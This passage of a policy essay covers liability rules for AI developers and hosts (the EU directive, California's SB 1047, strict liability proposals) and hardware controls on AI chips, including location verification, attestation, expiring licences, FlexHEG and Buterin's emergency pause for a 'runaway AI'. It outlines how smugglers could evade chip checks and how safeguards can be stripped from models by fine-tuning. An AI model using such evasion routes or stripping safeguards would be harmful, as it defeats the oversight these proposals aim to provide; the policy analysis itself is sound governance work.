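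Control also matters for defects that appear later. A manufacturer is normally not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the cause is software, or a missing safety update, that is still within its control. The provider of a hosted model can update the model at any time, so it remains responsible. A developer that has published weights cannot update other people's copies, so its defence is much more likely to succeed. A claimant could argue that the directive also treats modifications the manufacturer authorised as within its control, and that an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. If courts accepted that argument, open-weight developers would be liable for far more defects.

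None of this would help the pensioner recover her savings, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French analysis, concludes that a company selling an AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. If the fraud had made the pensioner ill, she would still have to show that the calling tool was defective. Courts judge this by the safety that the public has a right to expect, taking foreseeable use into account. The directive's examples of foreseeable misuse are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, which are very different from organised crime.

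The rules are stronger against careless manufacturers of the products criminals attack. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. It can also be liable for failing to supply security updates. This resembles Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked devices liable, except that the manufacturer pays. The rules would apply whether the hacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or none.

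The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims under national law easier to bring. It could have helped people with purely financial losses where national law allowed such claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Calls for a replacement have grown since. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups were openly divided by late October. A Green member in favour of new rules told colleagues: "If a phone charger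 explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### California's rule on modified models

California came close to making developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* quotes a passage that refers to a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model, or a derivative of one, that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Under the bill, critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

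SB 1047's definition of "derivative" included copies that other people had fine-tuned. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model. Below that amount, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what the altered copy might do. Most tampering costs far less than $10 million, so this duty would have covered almost every attempt to remove a model's safeguards. The EU directive places responsibility for a substantial modification on the person who made it, however little it cost, whereas SB 1047 would have placed it on the original developer, a company that the authorities could find.

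Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models without considering whether people were using them in risky settings. Many opponents had called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the cost threshold would have exempted most open models, possibly including Meta's Llama 3. He objected to the threshold because he thought training cost would soon be a poor guide to danger.

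The dispute over who should be liable for a model's use continued after the veto. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* would place liability mainly on developers, on the grounds that they can prevent harm at the lowest cost to society. It would treat the most capable models as inherently dangerous products and their developers as manufacturers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard took the opposite view in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He compared a model to a web browser or a calculator, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, and warned that if makers were liable, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. He wanted to regulate uses in areas such as health care and criminal justice instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also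 worries, in *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, that making developers pay for users' misuse could suppress AI development. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial stake.

The Center's argument about cost works well for hosted models, because their developers can add a filter or close an account. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer prevent misuse cheaply, and the deployer or host is often better placed to do so.

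### Hosts of Chinese models

An American court would struggle to make Chinese developers pay for harm done with their models, but the US companies that host those models are much easier to sue. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have allowed US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, or publishing a warning to discourage companies from using their models. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all three plans.

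The idea returned to public discussion in July 2026, after a new version of Moonshot AI's Kimi came close to the best American models. By then, some officials who had opposed restrictions had left the White House. In August the administration introduced voluntary pre-release reviews for closed models, under a system that explicitly did not restrict open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the hosting order as one of several tools the government could still use, and said the government's approach to Chinese models was far from settled.

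Authorities can enforce host liability without the developer's cooperation and without finding everyone who has a copy, which gives it a practical advantage over most other controls on published weights. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users will prefer to pay a host. A host that expects to be liable has good reason to check its customers and investigate complaints.

The 2025 proposal, though, concerned security breaches, such as a hidden weakness that exposed customers' data, and would not obviously have made a host pay for a customer's fraud. Even a careful company may also be unable to guarantee security. A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that Chinese models can have security properties that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If a rule makes hosts guarantee the absence of defects they cannot test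 for, many will drop the models, and the effect will be close to a ban.

Some of their customers would then switch to American models, and others would run the Chinese models themselves. The congressional report also found that US businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Strict rules for hosts could make tracking harder by moving users from companies that keep records to private machines. A duty to take reasonable care, with clear requirements for checking customers and responding to complaints, would give customers less reason to leave.

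### Strict liability for frontier developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that liability should do much more to restrain the companies developing the most advanced AI. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he compares them to drivers, who have a reason to avoid unnecessary trips and not to text at the wheel if they have to pay damages to the people they hit. Weil wants AI companies to have a similar reason to take the right amount of care, and believes that existing tort law, with some changes, could provide it.

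The first change would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, making companies strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Under negligence, a claimant has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe. A company that followed the industry's usual methods might owe nothing, even if those methods were plainly inadequate.

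Strict liability alone cannot deal with the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a large enough disaster might leave no functioning courts. Weil therefore proposes that courts impose punitive damages, an extra payment on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* calls this his most provocative proposal.

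Suppose that an AI project has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which its developer could never pay for. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million, but the developer can ignore most of it. To correct this, a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion costs the developer $10 million on average, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe. The method works only if both accidents would come from the same kind of failure, so that preventing one helps prevent the other.

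US courts could not easily do this today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. In the example, they are a hundred times the compensation. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, on which experts disagree by orders of magnitude. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would at least pay something for a risk that ordinary damages do not cover, but the amount could be badly wrong.

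Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, with some additions. He would let a jury consider a claim without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved in a way closely resembling a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people had a right to expect. He objects to strict liability mainly because it gives too little weight to benefits that go to other people. This matters particularly for open weights, because when a developer gives a model away, most of its value goes to users. If the developer had to pay for all the harm users did, it might withhold a model whose benefits far exceeded its harms.

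Ramakrishnan also identifies a problem that better liability rules would not solve. Liability can discourage developers from studying and disclosing risks, because their written findings may become evidence in a future lawsuit. Society depends on developers for much of its knowledge about those risks, so he concludes that governments urgently need rules that apply before harm occurs, with officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate properly.

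Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks tort law suits the use of AI better than its development at the frontier. When a business uses AI to give medical advice or manage a building, a court can compare its conduct with established standards. Frontier developers have few such standards, so a jury would have to invent them after an accident. Ball would rather have contracts settle most disputes between developers and their customers. In a 2025 paper on private governance, he proposed letting developers voluntarily meet standards set by government-approved private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He nevertheless grants, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that supporters of liability have a point when they expect it to start a "race to the top" in safety. He also asks whether individuals and small businesses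 with little expertise should bear all the risk of an AI system's errors.

A reader who replied to him on Hyperdimensional objected that contracts leave out the most important cases. People injured by a model, like the pensioner, may never have dealt with its developer, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. Weil has a stronger argument here, since tort law exists partly to protect such bystanders. He also defends state liability law against proposals to suspend it. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he answers Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas who had supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. Frazier feared that differing state rules would put small developers at a disadvantage, and thought it too early to rely on tort law while standards for AI were still forming.

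Whether liability is an alternative to withholding open weights depends largely on who is liable. A developer that is strictly liable for everything people do with its model can reduce that risk after release only by offering a hosted service instead of publishing the weights. Many developers would stop publishing their best weights, and insurers might insist on it. This could prevent more misuse than suing users does, but it would bring back the closed models and identity checks that Buterin wanted to avoid. Limiting liability to users, deployers and hosts would keep publication legal and affordable, but would have little effect on a criminal with a private copy.

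## The case for controls built into AI chips

A criminal with a private copy of a model may have no hosting company, no known address and too few assets to be worth suing, but he still needs hardware to run it. Supporters of hardware controls want to make use of that need. If AI chips could provide proof of what they were running, or block certain uses, governments might let weights circulate freely and regulate the computing instead.

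Gomes fears that restricting open weights pushes their use out of sight, and he proposes hardware controls instead. He compares weights to encryption software, which the US government failed to contain in the 1990s because anyone could copy it. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because somebody has to manufacture and ship them, and few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so rules binding these two companies would cover much of the world's new AI hardware.

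Gomes doesn't expect hardware to work alone. His paper matches five threats to the controls that might reduce them, in four layers.

| Threat | Hardware | Software | Institutions | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Signed records of training runs; limits on computing for unverified work | Safety tests before release and after modification | Mandatory adversarial testing; norms for releases | Product liability for deployers of modified models |
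| Copying a model through theft or distillation | Protected areas of a chip that keep weights secret | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registries of models' origins; licensing | Intellectual property claims |
| Secret large-scale use | Proof of what a chip is running; a ban on duplicate copies | Metering and monitoring | Audits and reporting duties | Liability for platforms that host unverified models |
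| Evasion of sanctions | Location limits; export checks on the chip | None | Export enforcement; cooperation between governments | Penalties for suppliers, intermediaries and careless computing providers |
| Large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development | Limits on computing for unverified work | Output filters; restrictions on use | International standards; incident reports | Criminal and civil liability for foreseeable harm |

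The hardware controls look weakest against the removal of safeguards. Gomes's proposed starting rule would record only training runs above a set amount of computation, and he acknowledges that removing a model's refusals takes a negligible amount. To catch it, the threshold would have to be so low that chips recorded almost everything people did with them. Limits on unverified work are more promising against someone who already has a copy of the weights. A chip with such a limit would run approved software at full speed and everything else slowly, which would hinder a large operation more than a small one.

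### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification is the hardware control closest to widespread use. It is meant to catch smugglers who send restricted chips to countries such as China. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance, and another machine cannot answer for it without the key.

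No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and a landmark there receives its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The true distance is usually well below the limit, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

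A smuggler cannot speed up a chip's reply, but a bad connection can slow it down. If the landmark waits 20 milliseconds for a reply, the chip might be in China or in a Singapore data centre with a congested network. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. The method also works badly near borders. Hanoi is within about 150 kilometres of China, and a chip that replies to a landmark there in 2 milliseconds could be up to 300 kilometres away. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, warns that smugglers could deliberately put chips where the estimate is ambiguous.

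Satellite positioning would be more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that timed replies would be much harder to fake. It estimated that a software-only version could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Engineers have since demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

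The signing can happen in ordinary software, in firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or in the chip's circuits. R Street, summarising an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that software is the cheapest and least secure option, while new circuits are the most secure but cannot help with chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware that uses the chip's trusted execution environment, which keeps keys and data away from the rest of the machine. A firmware update could add location checks to many existing chips, but some chips covered by US export controls have no such environment.

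An attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract even a well-protected key. A smuggler could then use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the landmark while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same design.

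R Street also objects that location checks could make honest users less secure. The trusted execution environment exists to isolate sensitive work, and connecting it to a tracking network would give attackers a new way in. The landmarks would also become targets, and CSET thought a global system would need between 39 and 500 of them. An attacker who delayed their signals could make legitimate chips look smuggled and give investigators many false leads. R Street does not report that anyone has carried out such an attack, but the possibility is a good reason to test the system before making it compulsory.

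### How much smuggling there is

The case for this expense depends on the scale of smuggling, which nobody knows well. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many would be enough for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

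Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total amount smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security used statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise stresses that the estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

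Trade records support the view that smuggling is large. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not prove that all the missing servers contained restricted chips. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records and company ownership to identify other likely routes, including purchases by universities and a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million also reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

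The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has trouble tracking such shipments. Most of the chips never pass through the United States, because American companies design them but have them made abroad. A chip may then go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these companies can divert it.

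### What CSET concluded

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment of whether location checks would help. It judged each method by its accuracy and security, and by whether regulators could repeat it and verify the result. Only timing a chip's replies and inspecting it in person met the standard, while satellite positioning, inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in for examination fell short.

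The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of those two methods. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. All the scenarios come from one model of how smuggling works, so the result is less decisive than it might seem from their number. But it makes sense that sending inspectors around the world costs more than sending signals, especially as the number of chips grows. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

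CSET concluded that the government could afford a system of timed replies, though it would not be cheap. The system would produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but nobody can say how many would give up. CSET also thought that supporters had given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It advised the government to let companies try different approaches before BIS imposed one, and to make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it had been resold several times. An independent body certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip company might not want to find out that its customers were smugglers.

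### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters of powerful AI chips would have to equip them with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence that anyone had diverted or tampered with them.

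Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on covered chips that go abroad. The department could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including periodic inspections, and would not have to require timed replies. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly points out that owners could hide smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection, so inspectors should arrive at random times or with very little notice. Another option is for companies to attest that their chips are where they should be, which would not meet CSET's standard.

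The department's choice would depend partly on what it considered feasible, because the bill calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. That wording gave chip companies a reason to argue that tracking was infeasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

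Nvidia's engineers may have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him during technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it does not show that Nvidia could build a tracking system that smugglers cannot defeat.

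On November 30, Nvidia gave some public evidence that it could track chips when it announced stricter checks on how customers use its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses servers' operating data and signal delays to assess whether they are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Smugglers will not install it voluntarily, but if chips that should be reporting stop doing so, Nvidia will know which customer to ask.

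Congress was close to passing the bill in early December. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that lawmakers had moved in July to add it and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and that China's government objected that they threatened global supply chains. One of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed and that lawmakers might release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over 50 years, so the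 measures have a good chance of becoming law.

Supporters emphasise that the Chip Security Act would not let the US government switch off chips abroad. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, states in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip working outside a permitted area. It does not prohibit companies from adding either.

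Foreign customers may worry about such features whatever the law requires. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American experts. Whether or not the regulator believed the claims, a law requiring location checks would make similar accusations more plausible and might help Chinese chipmakers find customers.

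The bill has a more basic limit for open weights because it covers only chips that companies export to foreign countries or transfer within them. It would do nothing about a criminal in Ohio who runs a downloaded model on a chip bought there. Nor would it reveal what exported chips were doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese connections. A timed reply would be the same in both cases, and the same whether the chip was running a hospital's medical assistant or a model modified to write malicious software. Location checks can still make it harder for a foreign developer to assemble the hardware for its next model.

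### Proving what a chip is running

Attestation lets someone check what software a machine is running without having to trust its owner. When the machine starts, its trusted hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the software is altered, from the software it has loaded. The hardware signs the hash with its secret key and sends it to the checker, who compares it with the hash of the approved software and confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

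Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which combines attestation with encryption so that customers can process sensitive data without the cloud company seeing it. But the technology was designed for smaller jobs than running a large AI model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Most other systems run on ordinary processors, and Gomes cites tests with DeepSeek models in which GPUs were on average 12 times as fast.

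Some of the research he relies on is even further from what his rules would need. He wants the most capable models tied to verified installations so that nobody can secretly duplicate them, and cites a prototype that moves protected programs safely between machines. The prototype interrupted service for 0.7 seconds when moving programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take up about 1.4 terabytes, or nearly 90 million times as much, even if each parameter needed only half a byte.

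In principle, attestation could cover a model's weights as well as the software that runs them. Chips could then reject models whose hashes a government had listed as dangerous, but this would fail almost immediately, because changing one of a model's billions of numbers gives it a completely different hash with no noticeable change in its answers. Chips could instead run only models on an approved list. That would block modified models, but also every harmless one that nobody had submitted for approval. People would need permission to use weights that they could still freely download.

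Attestation also has no effect unless somebody demands it. A cloud company can refuse to serve customers who will not prove what they are running, and two governments can ask each other for proof that they are keeping an agreement. Nobody can require proof from the owner of a private machine unless the chip needs approval to run.

### Licences that expire

One way to prevent unauthorised use of a chip is to give it a licence with an expiry date. The regulator signs a file that identifies the chip and states how long it may operate. The chip checks the signature and the date before it runs. After the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new one. To renew the licence, the owner might have to show where the chip is, let an inspector visit or supply records of large training runs.

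Gomes points out that the chip can check its licence offline and that somebody can deliver a new licence by hand, which matters for military bases and factories that keep their computers off the internet. The chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back and firmware that its owner cannot replace.

Expiring licences have an advantage over location checks because the owner has to act to keep the chip running. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from a tracking network, it keeps working and investigators have to find it, whereas a disconnected chip with an expiring licence eventually stops. A regulator could also halt all licensed chips by refusing renewals, as proposals for an emergency pause have suggested.

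No US law requires such licences for AI chips. Gomes mentions that in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposed continuous licensing for chips that power certain frontier models. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced GPUs to have a valid licence before they could connect. Manufacturers could probably add a simple licence check to some existing chips through a firmware update, but owners who wanted to avoid the check might refuse the update. New chips could ship with the check built in.

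A licence controls whether a chip can run, but not which model it runs, so a criminal who buys a chip legally and renews its licence on time can use it to run an altered model. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence, but only after somebody had connected that chip with the misuse.

### Limits on connecting chips

A regulator could also limit how many chips work together. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip that cannot communicate quickly with others is of little use for such training. To enforce a limit, each chip would identify the chips connected to it, check their signatures and block high-speed connections once the group reached a maximum size. An owner could apply for permission to build a larger cluster.

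Petrie and colleagues include a maximum cluster size among the basic rules for small-scale chip users. The limit is appealing because most owners would never notice it. A laboratory with eight chips could use them as it liked without telling anyone, but a company that wanted a cluster of 10,000 would have to explain why.

The limit would restrict training new models more than running old ones, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A regulator could lower the limit until the largest open-weight models no longer fitted on the permitted number of chips, but this would also disrupt ordinary research and business. Owners could try to evade the limit by linking small groups of chips over slower connections, so each chip would have to restrict the total data it exchanged as well as the number of chips it connected to. Like expiring licences, this is mainly a design for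 future chips.

### FlexHEG

Petrie and colleagues combine these controls in a single proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In their report, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, they suggest that the United States and China might both prefer to limit dangerous AI development if each could be sure that the other was doing the same. But ordinary inspections could reveal military or commercial secrets, and there may be no inspector whom both trust. FlexHEG would instead put a small device next to every chip to do the inspecting.

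A separate guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It could read the data and instructions going in and out, and some of the chip's internal activity. Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their measurements and issue a signed statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without disclosing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The owner could use the processor only to prove such claims, or the processor could also enforce rules by blocking computations that broke them.

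Both chips and their memory would sit inside a sealed enclosure with sensors. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys, and the chip could no longer sign statements that others would believe. The designers could also have the circuit blow thousands of microscopic fuses and destroy the AI chip. They would keep this circuit independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

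Firmware updates would let governments change the rules as they learned more about AI. The guarantee processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it, much like an expiring licence. Depending on how the system was set up, the owner, a national regulator or a group of governments could set the rules.

FlexHEG could also let a developer distribute a model with encrypted weights that only approved devices could read. A foreign hospital could then run the model on its own machines, with its own data, and the developer could not monitor its use or cut off its access. But the hospital could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. For a dangerous model that nobody has yet published, this is an attractive compromise between open weights and a hosted service, though users could not modify the model freely.

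That compromise still depends on withholding the readable weights. If a developer publishes them, or a thief copies them before encryption, people can run them on any chip without a guarantee processor. Gomes's plan to tie the most capable models to verified installations also depends on withholding their readable weights. He presents hardware controls as a way to keep weights in wide circulation, but his rules would end unrestricted copying of the strongest models.

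FlexHEG is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers could build some version of it, though they expect early ones to be less secure or to support only simple rules. The enclosure is supposed to withstand governments as well as other opponents, and a government with a well-equipped laboratory is much harder to resist than a thief. They also list as a limit that the proposal could govern only the frontier of AI. Manufacturers might add parts of it to existing hardware, but the full system would need new chips, and older ones would keep running for years without it.

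Gomes thinks partial coverage would be enough to start with. Governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer over many years, by setting stricter standards for new products while old ones wore out. The comparison works better for training future models, which takes large numbers of recent chips, than for running models that are already public. Old cars do less total damage as they become rarer, but someone may need only one old chip to run a small model.

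### Who would control the rules

Whoever can change the rules on the world's AI chips has a great deal of power, which is a problem for a proposal meant to avoid concentrating control of AI. Gomes takes this seriously and cites warnings that governments could use chip controls to watch legitimate research, favour certain companies or shut down computing they found inconvenient. Even close US allies might refuse to buy chips that the US government could switch off.

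These mechanisms differ in how much power they give whoever controls them. A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is and need not disclose anything about its work. Attestation can reveal which software someone uses, though a careful design would disclose only whether the software meets a rule. Expiring licences and compulsory updates are more dangerous, because whoever holds the signing key can stop a chip or change what it will run. Anyone who stole the key could do the same to millions of machines at once.

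Gomes proposes splitting the key among several parties, so that a chip would accept a restriction only if enough of them signed it. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that require more than one person's approval. He would also log every enforcement decision in tamper-evident records. Independent auditors could check these records, and civil society groups could see them and challenge decisions. The rules would lapse unless governments renewed them. An international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set standards and investigate violations.

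These safeguards would make the controls harder to abuse but slower to use. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign a new rule, neither could use the controls against the other, but either could block a response to a threat it did not consider urgent. If Washington alone could sign rules, it could act within hours, but China would have a strong reason to build chips without the controls. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering and suggests relaxing export restrictions for manufacturers that include the controls. Access to more customers might persuade Nvidia, but it would not persuade a government determined to keep its computing free of foreign control.

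## The case for a pause option on large-scale hardware

Buterin wants governments to set up a way to stop most industrial AI chips at once in an emergency, by withholding the permission they need to run. His soft pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare if AI was becoming dangerous.

He thinks a year or two could be extremely valuable, because people work much faster on a problem they believe is urgent. In *d/acc* he suggests that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The pandemic provides the best evidence for a milder version of this claim. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the US programme Operation Warp Speed helped deliver Covid-19 vaccines in about a year, instead of the usual five to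 ten. That is roughly a five- to tenfold gain, far less than a hundredfold, and almost everyone wanted the vaccines to succeed.

### How the soft pause would work

Manufacturers would add a small trusted chip to industrial AI hardware. The chip would let the hardware run only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Any one body could start a pause by not signing, and the hardware would shut down within about a week. It would run again only with all three signatures. Gomes's split key has the opposite default, because his chips would accept a new restriction only if several parties signed it.

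The same weekly signatures would work on every device, so nobody could keep the US Army's chips running while shutting down a Chinese company's. The hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof (a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except that a claim is true) that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so the bodies couldn't secretly give one to a favoured customer. This matters to Buterin because he worries most about militaries, and governments could exempt them, and then other important users, from a pause that relied on legal orders.

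Buterin leaves out consumer hardware because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops. He aims for 90 to 99% rather than 100% because he doesn't want to coerce small countries that refuse to take part. He also expects the inconvenience of the weekly signature to discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. A data centre can easily go online once a week, but laptop owners would hate having to do so.

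He chose hardware because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power across several generations, especially in the early versions of each new approach. A limit on computing power should therefore stay useful longer than a rule about what a model costs to train. He thinks that if people ever had to fight a runaway AI, cutting its computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide who won.

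Buterin also wants the limit to apply to everyone equally. He objects that export controls are based on the idea that only "our side" can be trusted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should win a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power.

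A pause that applied equally to all industrial chips would stop useful work along with dangerous training runs. A hospital's diagnostic system running on those chips would shut down, and so would much of the research on defences that the pause was supposed to allow time for.

### A standing option or a ban on data centres

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, reported that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so, and that he worried about the unregulated growth of AI and its effects on jobs and children. Vitalik Buterin replied on X that policymakers and engineers should build a pause button to use if the risks became more acute, instead of slowing AI immediately. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders'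 Call*, he also thought that limits on large facilities could hurt smaller, decentralised ones.

A moratorium would cost money immediately, whether or not AI ever became dangerous. It would also leave existing data centres running, so it could not reduce computing power in an emergency. A pause button costs little until somebody uses it, and then it takes existing computing power offline. However, Congress could pass a moratorium without waiting for new hardware or for other countries to sign an agreement.

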